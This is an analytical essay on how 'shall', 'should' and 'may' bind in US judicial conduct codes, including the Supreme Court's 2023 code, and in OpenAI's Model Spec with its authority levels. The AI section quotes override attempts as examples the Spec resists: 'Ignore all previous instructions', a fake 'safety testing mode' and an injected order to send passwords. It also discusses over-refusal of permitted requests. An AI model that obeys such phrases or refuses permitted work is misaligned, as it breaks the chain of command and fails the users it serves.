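States already had commissions that could discipline judges when they adopted the 1990 Model Code, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new verbs from the effect of enforcement. The federal courts are a better test. Lower-court federal judges have a code that kept "should", and anyone can file a complaint against them. Supreme Court justices have had a similar code since 2023, but it has no complaint process. A federal statute on recusal, meaning stepping aside from a case, covers both groups and uses "shall".

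### "Should" in the lower federal courts

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, adopted its first code in 1973. The history at the front of its *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* (2019) lists "substantial revisions" in September 1992, two years after the ABA changed its verbs. The Conference kept "should" in those revisions, and the history gives no reason. A federal judge still "should dispose promptly of the business of the court", as in the ABA's 1972 code.

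The Conference didn't define "should" either, and its commentary gives mixed evidence of how binding the word is. Judges "must comply with the law and should comply with this Code", which suggests that the Code is less binding than the law. But where Canon 2 uses "should avoid" for impropriety, its commentary uses "must avoid" and calls the rule a prohibition.

The only "shall" in the text of the first three canons is in Canon 3C(1), which says that a judge "shall disqualify himself or herself" from a case in which the judge's impartiality might reasonably be questioned. The provision closely follows section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, which imposes the same duty on every federal judge and justice. The Conference probably used "shall" because Congress had already made the duty compulsory, and "should" would have misled judges about the law.

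Discipline rests on another statute, the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. Anyone can send a written complaint to the clerk of the court of appeals for the judge's circuit. The circuit's chief judge can dismiss it or appoint a committee of judges to investigate, and the circuit's judicial council then decides what to do. The Act covers conduct that harms the effective running of the courts, whatever verb the Code uses. According to the Conference's commentary, the Code may provide standards for these proceedings. A council can therefore discipline a judge for something the Code says she "should not" do. The Conference lists the ABA's factors for deciding whether to discipline a judge and adds one, the judge's intent.

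Councils do use this power, and an undefined "should" has not stopped the system from working. CBS News' *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms* reports that a district judge in Georgia received a private reprimand after an investigation found that she had had sex with a police officer in her chambers. In Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill*, lawyers say the Act has worked well for nearly fifty years, although the long suspension of appeals judge Pauline Newman has exposed gaps that a new bill might close.

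### Fifty-three "shoulds" and no "shall"

The 1980 Act does not cover Supreme Court justices. After news reports about luxury trips that some of them had accepted, the Supreme Court (2023) issued its own Code of Conduct on 13 November 2023, which all nine justices signed. They said that the lack of a code had led to the "misunderstanding" that they regarded themselves as free of any ethics rules, and that the Code largely codified principles that had long governed their conduct.

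Sarah Lipton-Lubet, who heads the campaign group Take Back the Court, criticised the Code by counting its verbs, but accounts of her count differ. Buckwalter-Poza's *The Insufficiencies of the Supreme Court's So-Called Code of Conduct* gives 53 uses of "should" and six of "shall" and "must" combined. *The Supreme Court's New Ethics Rules* reports all six as "must", and a radio journalist repeats that version in The Week's *The Supreme Court finally has a code of ethics. Will it matter?*

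Both versions are correct, because the document contains no "shall". Of its 53 "shoulds", 45 are in the text of the canons, four in their headings and four in the commentary. All six "musts" are in the commentary, and only two impose a duty on a justice. An associate justice must get the chief justice's approval before accepting pay for teaching, and the chief justice must get the Court's. Two others concern how to read the canons and how to think about recusal, one refers to members who "must withdraw" from a case, and the last is in a quotation from a retired justice.

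The count is a poor measure of how strict the Code is. The lower-court code also uses "should" almost everywhere, so the count does little to distinguish the two codes. The count also misses binding language that uses neither verb, such as the rules that a justice may help to manage a business "only if" her family controls it and "may not" accept payment for a speech.

Buckwalter-Poza thinks that replacing the ABA's "shall" with "should" turned a requirement into "a mere suggestion". The text doesn't fully support her. The justices wrote that a justice "should not knowingly make public comment" on the merits of a pending case, then called this rule a "prohibition" in the next sentence. They also called various "should not" rules "restrictions" and "limitations", words that don't suit advice. But in the commentary, they described many of the canons as general principles that inform conduct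 and leave room for discretion.

In July 2026, two justices treated a "should not" in the Code as a prohibition. Under Canon 4D(4), a justice "should not disclose or use nonpublic information" for purposes unrelated to her duties. When a senator asked Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Elena Kagan what the Court had done about prediction markets, where people can bet on the outcome of its cases, Barrett replied, "That's already covered," and Kagan agreed. Fritze (2026), in *Supreme Court faces scrutiny over potential 'loopholes' in prediction markets policy*, likewise reports that the Code "bars" justices from using such information.

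Senator Chris Van Hollen still asked the chief justice for an express ban on taking part in these markets at all. He has a point. A justice who bets on her own Court's ruling is using inside information, but one who bets on an election probably isn't, and Canon 4D(4) doesn't clearly cover her bet. Changing "should not" to "shall not" wouldn't fix that.

### The recusal rule

Critics have a better case on recusal. The justices based their Code on the lower-court one but changed "shall" to "should" for disqualification. Under Canon 3B(2), a justice "should disqualify" herself where her impartiality might reasonably be questioned. The wording on the duty to hear cases, in the sentence before, is firmer; a justice "is presumed impartial and has an obligation to sit unless disqualified".

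The justices also wrote a narrower test. Impartiality is in question only if a reasonable, "unbiased" person who knows everything relevant would doubt that the justice could be fair. In *LDAD's Lauren Rikleen* (Conrad, 2024), the director of Lawyers Defending American Democracy wondered who that person could be. The test is less novel than she implies, because the lower-court commentary has a similar one for apparent impropriety, in which reasonable minds know the circumstances that "a reasonable inquiry" would disclose. But an outsider could make that inquiry, while a justice may be the only person who knows all the circumstances of a friendship or a holiday.

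The Court defended its approach in the commentary. When a district judge steps aside, another can take the case, but nobody can replace a justice. The Court agrees to hear a case if four justices vote to, so after one recusal the person appealing needs four votes out of eight instead of four out of nine. She needs five votes to win, so a justice's absence has the same effect as a vote against her. A four-four tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place and may leave the country without a uniform rule.

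These are real drawbacks, and a code for the Court should account for them. They justify an exception, and the justices wrote one, under which "the rule of necessity may override the rule of disqualification". In its usual form, the old rule of necessity lets a disqualified judge hear a case that nobody else can hear. But an exception doesn't require a weaker verb, because the ABA's 2007 code has the same exception alongside a "shall". The justices quoted that code's comment on the point.

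The Justices also did not explain the change from "shall" to "should". Their list of differences between their recusal provisions and the lower courts' includes the duty to sit and the omission of the procedure for parties to waive a disqualification, but not the change of verb. They also wrote that they follow the same statutory standards as other federal judges. Perhaps they thought the verb made no difference because section 455 binds them anyway. If so, "shall" would not have added to their obligations.

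The Brennan Center's *What's Missing from the Supreme Court's Ethics Code* (2023) objects that the justices gave no guidance on when necessity should override recusal. It adds that if recusals do so much damage, the Code should have tightened the rules on gifts and investments so that fewer would be needed. That seems right, because a justice can already avoid some recusals by selling shares but can't return a gift such as a fishing trip.

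### Whether "shall" would help

The ethics watchdog CREW makes the strongest case for "shall" in *The Supreme Court's toothless Code of Conduct is an important step*. CREW considers "should" tolerable in the lower courts because outsiders can file complaints there, but it considers mandatory wording crucial at the Supreme Court, where they can't. The drafting group that Rikleen represents also chose "shall" for its model code, to make clear that the standards were requirements.

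CREW's best example concerns gifts. The Judicial Conference's gift regulations are mandatory. According to *Ethics Essentials*, a summary of the rules for federal judges, a judge "shall not" accept a gift from anyone doing business with her court, with specified exceptions. Under the justices' Code, a justice "should comply" with those regulations. If "should" is only advice, the justices have advised themselves to obey a binding rule. In the commentary, the justices write that they "comply with" the regulations, but this describes what they do and doesn't settle whether "should" is binding.

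Others think the verb is a secondary problem. The Brennan Center says the basic fault is that each justice has the final say on whether she has followed the rules. Vladeck (2023), a law professor, argues in his newsletter (*Bonus 53*) that even the most rigorous rules won't mean much unless someone puts pressure on the justices to follow them. He wants Congress to create an inspector general for the federal courts.

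The evidence favours this second group, mainly because of section 455. Congress has told justices since long before 2023 that they "shall" disqualify themselves, so the wording CREW wants already exists for the most important rule, but it hasn't ended the disputes. Sneed (2026) notes in *Supreme Court adopts automated recusal software to avoid ethics conflicts* that Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch were criticised for taking part in cases involving their own publishers. Whether or not the critics are right, the mandatory wording gave them no way to get an answer, because the Court refers a request for recusal to the justice concerned.

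Another statute shows that a weak verb matters little when a strong sanction backs it. Under Canon 4A(5) of the Code, a justice "should not practice law", but under section 454 of the U.S. Code, a justice who does so "is guilty of a high misdemeanor".

| Rule | Verb | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-court judge's duty to be courteous | should | Judicial council, after a complaint |
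| Lower-court judge's duty to step aside | shall | Judicial council, or a higher court on appeal |
| Justice's duty to step aside, under the 2023 Code | should | Nobody, short of impeachment by Congress |
| Justice's duty to step aside, under section 455 | shall | Nobody, short of impeachment by Congress |
| Justice's duty not to practise law | should not (Code), a crime (statute) | Prosecutors, or Congress by impeachment |

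Public criticism can also put pressure on justices, even without formal sanctions. Vladeck thinks it is significant that such criticism drove them to adopt a code at all, and the Brennan Center sees some value in their signatures, since critics can now cite a specific rule that a justice has accepted. The wording matters for this kind of criticism. If a rule says "should" rather than "shall", a justice accused of ignoring it can reply that it was advice, and the public has no definition with which to contradict her.

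Critics may also have focused too much on the verb. The justices added "knowingly" to several rules, including the one against lending the prestige of their office to private interests. The lower-court code says a judge "should" not lend it, without that qualifier. Under the Court's version, a justice whose name helps a donor's business has followed the rule if she didn't realise it, and changing "should" to "shall" would not alter that. Another complaint, published on SCOTUSblog, was that the Court had left out most of the lower-court commentary, where federal judges find much of their detailed guidance. The Court considered much of it inapplicable to justices.

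### Proposals and changes up to late 2026

The Court does not appear to have amended the Code since 2023, but in February 2026 it announced software that checks for conflicts by comparing the parties and lawyers in each case with lists from each justice's chambers. It also began asking parties to include their stock symbols in filings. Lower courts have used similar software since 2007. Many of the recusal rules apply only if a justice knows of an interest, so software that alerts her to it may prevent more breaches than a stronger verb would, although she still decides what to do about the alert.

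Kagan and Barrett discussed enforcement before Congress in July 2026. CNN's *Justices Kagan and Barrett discuss security, emergency docket and ethics* (2026) reports that Kagan supported some way of enforcing the Code but called its design "an extremely difficult question". She didn't want the president or Congress to control enforcement, which leaves other judges, all of whom rank below the justices. Barrett was "less certain" that there should be an enforcement mechanism and worried about who would choose its panel.

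State supreme courts face the same difficulty, and most states have at least a partial answer. Roth (2026), in *New Hampshire's Judicial Ethics System Is a Model for U.S. Supreme Court*, contrasts these states with the US Supreme Court, which has no effective way to hold its members to account. Roth, who runs the campaign group Fix the Court, conceded to CNN that a constitutional scheme may be hard to devise, "but it's not impossible".

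Members of Congress have several bills ready:

- Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's bill, which he reintroduced in May 2025, would require the Court to adopt a code and procedures for complaints. An earlier version got through the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and went no further.
- Senator Cory Booker and Representative Daniel Goldman would have the Court set up one office for ethics advice and another to investigate complaints.
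- The Supreme Court Ethics Act would create an investigations counsel who takes reports from the public and publishes an annual account of what became of them. Senator Chris Murphy's *Murphy Reintroduces Bill Requiring Supreme Court to Follow Code of Ethics* (2026) announced its return on 28 July.

Murphy's bill would also require the Court's code to meet the standard of the lower courts' code, which would presumably restore the "shall" on disqualification and leave "should" nearly everywhere else. A justice would have to publish her reasons when she recuses herself and when she refuses a proper request to do so. At present only some justices explain their recusals. The requirement to publish reasons deserves more attention than it gets because, like the auditors' duty to record why they departed from a "should", it lets others criticise a decision without anyone having to sit in judgment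 on a justice.

The bills' prospects improved in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Raskin Seeks Judiciary Gavel, High Court Ethics Curbs* (Bublé, 2026) reports that Representative Jamie Raskin, who hopes to chair the House Judiciary Committee, has made Supreme Court ethics reform one of his top priorities. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where CBS News expects Democrats to hold between 54 and 56 seats, and President Trump might not sign an ethics bill.

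### Advice by choice, and "shall" without force

Some judiciaries present their conduct guidance as advice. The Canadian Judicial Council described its 1998 *Ethical Principles for Judges* as advisory and not as a list of prohibited behaviour. Canadian judges can still lose their posts for misconduct, because the same council investigates complaints and can recommend removal. In England and Wales, the *Guide to Judicial Conduct* is meant to help judges think through ethical questions. A separate office handles complaints, and the Lord Chancellor and the head of the judiciary decide on sanctions together.

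In both systems, a judge can discuss a hard question candidly with colleagues because the guidance isn't a list of disciplinary offences. She gets less warning of what will count as misconduct, but she knows how to take the guidance, unlike a federal judge reading an undefined "should".

By contrast, the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, which an international group of senior judges completed in 2002, use "a judge shall" throughout, yet they bind no judge until her own country gives them effect. The Principles assume that judges will answer to national institutions. Writing the standards with "shall" meant that a country could adopt them as they stood, much as a state adopts the Model Code.

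### What a reviewer adds

A disciplinary body can punish breaches, but its more important role is to provide an interpretation of the rule by someone other than the person bound by it. This matters more when the rule is vague, because nobody can be sure there was a breach until someone with authority decides. A precise rule depends less on such a body. If a justice testified as a character witness, everyone would know that she had done what the Code says she "should not", and she would face public criticism even if nobody could punish her.

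Suppose a federal district judge owns one share in a bank being sued in her court. Both federal codes kept the 1972 wording, "however small", so she has to step aside or, in most cases, sell the share. If she does neither, the bank's opponent can cite the share and ask a higher court to set aside her ruling. If she owns no shares but has spent several holidays with the bank's chairman, people could disagree about whether a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality, and a higher court can settle the question.

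A justice with the same share would break a rule, and any reporter could check this against her financial disclosures. If she had the same friendship instead, she would decide for herself what a reasonable person would think of it, and she might never have to explain her decision. This would be true whether the rule used "should" or "shall".

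## Musts, defaults and preferences in AI behaviour specifications

The justices wrote the code that governs them, and each applies it to herself. The company that builds an AI model sets out the model's rules in an AI behaviour specification, trains the model to follow them and tests whether it does. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec and first published it in May 2024. It covers which requests a model refuses, whose instructions take priority when they conflict, how honest the model is and what tone it takes. Anthropic, a rival company, publishes a constitution for its Claude models. The constitution mostly explains reasons and includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

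The quotations below come from the 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users under 18 that December. In August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false premises, cut some outdated guidance and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It did not announce any change to the authority levels, or any definitions of the verbs, in either update.

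### From the document to the model

OpenAI uses the Spec at several stages of building a model, and at some of them the model never reads the rules. The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* describes the Spec as guidance for researchers and data labellers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Suppose a user complains that his coworker types slowly, and a labeller has to choose between a sympathetic reply and a sarcastic one. She finds a rule in the Spec against gratuitous negativity and picks the sympathetic reply. The model learns from her choice, so the force of "should not" depends on how she interpreted the rule.

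According to the article, OpenAI was also exploring whether models could learn directly from the text. OpenAI now uses a roughly similar method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written policies and reason about them before answering.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. Whoever writes such a test has to decide whether a given answer fails, and an undefined "should" leaves that partly to their judgment.

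OpenAI has described the Model Spec's audience in two ways. The 2025 edition called everything after the overview "direct instructions to the model". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an explanatory post from March, describes the primary audience as "not the model but humans". Each description is probably true of different sentences, so any definition of "should" would have to work for labellers, testers and the public as well as for a language model.

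### "Must", "should" and "may" in the Model Spec

The Spec's definitions section covers "assistant", "tool", "token", "developer" and a few other terms, but not "must", "should" or "may". In one sentence, on text from untrusted sources, OpenAI wrote "MUST" in capitals, as internet engineers do in RFCs, but did not include the definition that gives the capitals their meaning there.

Three of the rules open with the same words, "The assistant should not", and differ completely in who can set them aside:

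| What the assistant "should not" do | Who can lift the rule |
|---|---|
| Provide detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities, including making weapons | Nobody |
| Generate erotica or extreme gore outside scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts | OpenAI |
| Engage in gratuitous abuse of individuals | Any user or developer who explicitly asks |

A judge who knew only the 1990 definitions would read all three as advice. She would make the same mistake with the document's most serious commitment, that OpenAI's models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms" such as genocide and the creation of nuclear weapons.

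"Should" can also vary in force within a single section. Under the heading on sexual content involving minors, OpenAI used it for an absolute prohibition, writing that such content "should never be produced" in any circumstances. A few lines later, OpenAI allowed non-graphic discussion for sex education and used "should" for a point of style, writing that the assistant "should maintain a factual tone".

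"Must" doesn't reliably mark the stricter rules in OpenAI's Model Spec either. The general ban on dangerous instructions uses "should not", but when OpenAI applied it to a recipe for methamphetamine it wrote "must not". I doubt that it meant the example to bind more strongly than the rule. OpenAI says dozens of people have written parts of the Spec, and they probably didn't all use the two words in the same way. Some uses of "must" are also quite soft. The assistant "must strive to follow all applicable instructions", which requires it to try, whereas it "must adhere strictly" to the limits a user has agreed for a task, and "no exceptions apply".

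"May" has at least three uses:

- It gives permission where the assistant "may provide a general overview of methamphetamine".
- It forbids where the assistant "may only pursue goals entailed by applicable instructions", or "may not" use a title or web address to fetch restricted content that the user hasn't supplied.
- It expresses mere possibility where the assistant "may sometimes encounter instructions that are ambiguous".

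Most readers will work these out from context, but the verbs alone do not distinguish the Spec's hard rules from its defaults and preferences. OpenAI conveys most of that information with a label beside each section title.

### An authority level for each rule

Every rule in the Spec, and every message in a conversation, has a level of authority. The levels run from Root, the highest, to Guideline, the lowest:

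| Level | Who can override a rule at this level during a conversation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No instructions for building a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message | No erotica outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | The company or person whose app uses the model | An app's instruction to give pupils hints, not answers |
| User | A user or developer, explicitly | No gratuitous abuse |
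| Guideline | A user or developer, explicitly or through context | No swearing |

Material such as web pages and quoted text ranks below all of these and has no authority. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to send her passwords somewhere, the model has to treat that order as information about the page.

The levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec have changed. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the order in the first version as platform, developer, user, tool. Until September 2025, the top level was called Platform and had the same authority as System. OpenAI then renamed it Root and put it above System, which, according to OpenAI, made clear which rules no conversation can change. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the second major version, describes the document as three specifications in one: a five-level chain of command,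 a set of safety rules and a set of performance rules. This division is helpful because OpenAI could rewrite every safety rule without changing the chain of command.

To find out which instructions apply, the model has to give each candidate instruction in the Spec and the conversation the level of the section or message that contains it. It then drops any that conflict with an applicable instruction at a higher level, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes, and follows the rest.

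In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user says he is a short, balding computer science professor and asks the assistant to roast him. The rule against abuse is at User level. His request has the same authority and comes later, so it overrides the rule. The ban on hateful content about protected groups is at Root level, so it still applies. In OpenAI's approved answer, the assistant jokes about his height and hairline. OpenAI marks a polite refusal as a violation.

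Suppose a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb. The ban on such instructions is at Root level, so nothing the user types can remove it, including a claim to be a historian, a warning that thousands will die without an answer, or an order to ignore all previous instructions. A message from OpenAI can't remove it either. In one of the Spec's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should ignore all safety policies, but the model is still supposed to refuse to write a sexual story about a high-school pupil.

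The label sets how binding the ban is, but no verb or authority level can define what counts as help with a bomb, so OpenAI uses examples. The model should refuse a user who says he is building a spherical bomb and wants its volume so that he can buy enough explosive. If a user only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of 1 metre, the model should give the formula and the answer, 4π/3 or about 4.2 cubic metres. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but only the first user stated an intention to build the bomb.

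### What one verb can't show

A reader of a rule for an AI model may want to know how strongly it binds, who can change it, and whether it takes priority over another rule. In the 1990 Model Code, the verb shows only how strongly a rule binds. That is nearly enough for judges, since a judge can rarely change a rule by asking, and phrases like "subject to the requirements of this Code" settle most disputes over priority. For a model that takes instructions from thousands of companies and many millions of people, the other two questions come up constantly.

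A rule can bind the model strictly and still be one that users can lift. The rule against abuse binds the model fully in an ordinary conversation, yet any user can lift it in a sentence. Conversely, the Root-level section on privacy contains a sentence that no user can lift but that requires very little: "When possible, citations should be used to validate any provided personal data". A strong verb would fit that sentence's place in the hierarchy but overstate its importance, while a mild verb would fit its content but suggest that users could switch it off.

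Even when nobody can change a rule, a user may decide what it requires. For example, an assistant that carries out tasks has to stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, such as a budget of $4,000 for a business trip. The rule is at Root level, so the user can't tell the assistant to disregard agreed scopes in general, but she can raise the budget to $5,000 at any time.

An instruction can take priority over another without being a hard rule. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set the model up as an algebra tutor and told it to give hints instead of solutions. A pupil types "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands the full working. The tutor should keep giving hints because developers outrank users, but the developer can remove the instruction at any time.

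The levels also don't settle conflicts between rules of the same rank. When two Root principles conflict, the model "should default to inaction". This works well when both rules are prohibitions, as most Root rules are, but a few require the model to act. Suppose a user sees smoke coming from the flat next door and asks for her neighbour's private mobile number. One Root rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, and another forbids it to give out private information. If it treats these as conflicting and defaults to inaction, it withholds the number. It can still urge her to call the fire brigade, so little is lost here, but the default favours the privacy rule only because that rule is a prohibition.

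The section on assuming good intentions is the most confusing. OpenAI labelled it Root, which means no one should be able to override it, yet it says the assistant's assumptions about users, for instance that they have positive intent, "serve as defaults only". The section doesn't explain this, but OpenAI probably meant that what a user actually says can override the assumptions, while a user can't order the model to stop interpreting people charitably in general.

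### How a default differs from advice

OpenAI calls defaults "overridable starting points" and the assistant's "best guess" at what someone wants when they haven't said. The rule against abuse shows that defaults differ from the hortatory "should" of 1990, despite sounding similar.

In the earlier example, a user complains about his slow coworker and hasn't asked for jokes. One sample answer is sarcastic, beginning "Wow, what a genius!", and OpenAI marks it as a violation. If the rule were only advice, that answer would only be in poor taste. The model has no authority to decide that this user would enjoy sarcasm.

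The professor's case shows the other half of the difference between a default and advice. Once he asks for a roast, the default stops applying, and a model that still refuses breaks the higher duty to do what the user asked. Advice doesn't work this way. If a court administrator tells a judge that she needn't cooperate on a new filing system, she does nothing wrong by cooperating anyway.

A default binds a model completely until someone with the authority to change it does so. It resembles a judge's duty to step aside from a case, which the parties, but not the judge, can waive. An auditor can depart from a "should" for a good reason, but a model needs someone else to release it from a default.

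The distinction is sharp at User level and much less so at Guideline level. OpenAI puts truthfulness and objectivity among the user-level defaults and requires an explicit instruction to change them, so that they don't "quietly drift based on vibes". Guidelines cover matters like tone, and context can override them. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, she implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The model has to infer this from her request, so it judges whether a rule that binds it still applies. If it infers wrongly, it has departed from the guideline on its own authority without knowing it.

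Reviewing the 2024 version, thezvi wrote that calling something a default implies a willingness to behave differently "if the situation calls for it, and ideally upon user request". The present guidelines work much like that, but the situation alone isn't enough to override the user-level defaults.

### One rule, redrafted

Under the published User-level rule against abuse, the assistant "should not engage in gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals", unless someone explicitly tells it to and the result breaks no other principle.

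The quickest way to adopt the 1990 scheme would be to add its definitions and leave this sentence unchanged. The rule would then become advice, and the sarcastic reply about the coworker would no longer break it. The bomb rule would also become advice, as Florida's ban on discriminatory clubs did.

A more careful drafter would change the verb:

> The assistant shall not engage in gratuitous abuse of individuals. It may do so if a user explicitly asks, unless another rule forbids it.

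The prohibition is now clear, but the permission is wrong. "May" in the 1990 sense gives discretion, so the model could turn the professor down. OpenAI treats turning him down as a violation, so the second sentence needs a duty too:

> The assistant shall not engage in gratuitous abuse of individuals. If a user explicitly asks for it, the assistant shall comply, unless another rule forbids it.

This wording gives the right result in both of OpenAI's examples, but it doesn't account for developers' instructions. If a company builds a homework helper for children and tells the model never to insult anyone, a pupil who asks for a roast should not get one. The drafter could add "or the developer has forbidden it", but would then need a similar exception in every other default in the document.

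With an authority label and no verb, the rule shrinks to this:

> [User] No gratuitous abuse of individuals.

A reader can tell from the label that users and developers can both lift the rule, that they have to do so explicitly, that a developer's instruction overrides a user's, and that the rule can't be used to excuse breaking a Root rule. She learns this once, from the description of the levels, and can apply it to every rule with the same label. The published text repeats some of it in its "unless" clause, which is redundant but probably helps a reader who has skipped the overview.

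The "[User]" label shows who can change the rule, but not how strictly to apply it. A labeller who reads an answer with one slightly snide remark can't tell whether to treat it as a failure or as less than ideal. If "must not" meant that every instance counts as a failure, and "should not" meant that an instance lowers an answer's score without failing it, then "[User] The assistant must not" would give her both pieces of information. She would still have to decide what counts as gratuitous.

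### The argument for defined verbs

The redrafting suggests a case for defining the verbs that doesn't depend on abandoning the labels. Set out in steps, it goes as follows:

1. A specification contains strict requirements, aims and options, and whoever applies it has to tell them apart.
2. The verbs in the present text don't separate them.
3. The authority levels don't separate them either, because they attach to whole sections and show who can override a rule.
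4. Defined verbs could do it, one sentence at a time.
5. The people and models that apply the specification would follow the definitions.
6. So developers should define their verbs.

OpenAI's examples grade answers at more than two levels, but it has no verb for the level in between. When a user writes "I want to shoot someone", the approved answer encourages him to talk to somebody he trusts, and offering advice on buying a gun is a violation. A bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is marked "Minor issues". OpenAI wants rules that let one reader write an answer to a realistic request that another reader will recognise as clearly within or outside the rules. It might still resist distinguishing degrees of strictness, because that test has only two results and seems to leave no room for them.

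The claim about the levels is right for the current Spec, though OpenAI could weaken it by dividing sections into smaller pieces. For example, making the sentence about citations a separate guideline would fix the mismatch between its mild content and its Root label, but would also let users switch it off, which OpenAI may not want. A rule's importance doesn't determine who can change it, so a system that records only one of these will sometimes mislead readers about the other.

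The assumption that readers would follow the definitions most needs evidence, since courts haven't always done so with "shall". A labeller with hundreds of answers to rate may forget that "should" has a special sense, and we would need to measure whether a language model treats the verbs differently at all. A Root rule in the Spec also complicates matters by directing the model to look beyond literal wording to the underlying intent. A model that follows this rule will treat a defined verb as strong evidence of what OpenAI wanted, much as a commission reads the judicial code as "rules of reason".

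Even if every step holds, a critic can answer that grading commands is the wrong way to improve a model's behaviour. A verb shows how firm a rule is but not what the rule is for, so it doesn't help in a case the drafters didn't foresee, whereas an explained reason can. The Spec lets a model translate or reformat dangerous material supplied by the user, because the user already has it and a translation adds little risk. Suppose a user pastes in part of a recipe for an explosive and asks the model to correct the spelling. A model that understands the reason can see that correcting "sulpher" is harmless but correcting a misspelt quantity is not. The rule would be just as hard to apply here with "must" as with "should". Anthropic's reliance on explanation in Claude's constitution reflects this view.

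I think this reply is right about unforeseen cases but weaker about hard rules. If a model refuses to help with a weapon only because it accepts a reason, a user can argue against that reason, for example by claiming that the information is already public or that more people will die without it. A flat command protects a rule like this from such arguments. OpenAI anticipated them and told the model to generally refuse to engage in them when they concern how higher-level instructions apply.

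OpenAI also answers the broader objection that a sufficiently capable model could work out good behaviour from an instruction to be helpful and safe. It accepts this for fields like mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but argues that intelligence doesn't settle which values to prefer when people disagree. It adds that if "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, people outside the company would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would in effect decide what to refuse.

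OpenAI also concedes that some rules exist only because earlier models weren't good enough, such as the advice to show the working before answering a hard calculation, which current models do anyway. Nor does it expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters, especially for systems that act on their own, which need to communicate uncertainty and avoid bad surprises. These requirements are hard to express with "must", "should" or "may". For example, "The assistant must avoid bad surprises" would be as binding as the rule about bombs but would give the model almost no guidance.

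Defined verbs could make it easier to check a model's answers against rules that OpenAI has already decided to write, but they would do little to help the company decide which rules to write or how a model should act where no rule exists.

### Where the comparison with judges fails

The 1990 code distinguished "shall" from "should" by whether a breach can lead to discipline. Nobody disciplines a model, so OpenAI couldn't copy those definitions. It would need to attach some other consequence to each verb. "Must" could mean that a new model has to pass a test before release, and "should" could mean that OpenAI measures the rate of failures and tries to reduce it.

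The timing also differs, because a commission weighs the seriousness of a judge's breach after it has happened, while OpenAI has to make most such judgments in advance, when it decides how heavily training should penalise one kind of mistake compared with another. If OpenAI doesn't state in the Spec that a snide remark matters less than a recipe for a nerve agent, the people who design the training have to make that judgment themselves.

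OpenAI can still find and correct breaches after release. It says that when training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the Spec. A judicial commission can't respond to a judge's misconduct by amending the canon. OpenAI also writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of what its models do, so some failures are always expected. A "must" in such a document can be a target that no released model yet meets, while a judge has to comply with a "shall" from the day it takes effect.

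A judge who breaks a rule also normally understands it, but a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. For example, it might learn to refuse requests that contain the word "bomb", and so turn away the user with the geometry question but help one who describes the device without naming it. OpenAI could define "must not" perfectly and still get this result, because the fault lies in what the model learned from the examples.

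A court disciplining judges can reasonably overlook an unusual lapse, as New Jersey's did with Judge Alvino, but developers training a model can't. The same model talks to a great many users, so if it insults them without being asked in one of every ten thousand conversations, it will do so every day.

Fair warning was one of the best reasons for the 1990 verbs, and it matters in both settings. Judges needed it because they could lose their office. With an AI model, it is mainly useful to those who rely on the model. A company that builds a homework helper, for example, needs to know before launch whether a pupil can get it to insult a classmate. The company can't learn this from the word "should" in the rule against abuse, but it can from the rule's label, which means that a pupil can lift the rule by asking, unless the insult is hateful content about a protected group or the company has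 told the model not to allow it.

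## How people and language models interpret "must", "should" and "may"

Adding definitions of "must", "should" and "may" to OpenAI's Model Spec would do little good unless labellers, testers and models interpreted the words accordingly. Most of the evidence on how people interpret them comes from medicine, where guideline writers have to distinguish required treatments from advisable and optional ones. The evidence on language models is newer, and much of it concerns a slightly different question from the one a drafter would ask.

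### Doctors and guideline writers

Lomotan, Michel and colleagues (2010), in *How “Should” We Write Guideline Recommendations*, invited the 1,332 people registered for a US health agency's conference to take an online survey. The 445 who responded, more than half of whom had helped to develop guidelines, read a clinical scenario with recommendations that used 12 different terms. For each term, they moved a slider between "No obligation" (0) and "Full obligation" (100) to show how much obligation they thought the guideline writers intended.

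Readers agreed about what "must" meant. Its median rating was 100, and the middle half of its ratings spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. Readers largely disagreed about the terms in between, including "should", and the ratings for these terms varied so widely that they overlapped.

The rating for "may" is higher than the 1990 Model Code would suggest, since permission alone creates no obligation. Readers probably assume that a committee only mentions treatments it thinks well of. The drafters of the 1972 judicial code seem to have relied on the same assumption when they wrote that judges "may" work on law reform.

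Writers and readers can also differ over the same word. In *Obligation of guideline recommendations*, Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues asked 136 German-speaking guideline developers to rate 13 terms on a 100-point scale, then compared the results with an earlier survey of guideline users. The two groups mostly agreed, but the developers rated "soll" (shall) 8.7 points more binding than the users did, and "sollte nicht" (should not) 6.6 points less binding. Weberschock and colleagues attribute the developers' discordant ratings to their technical knowledge of how to word recommendations. We would expect these modest gaps if drafters give a word a special strength and readers take it in its everyday sense.

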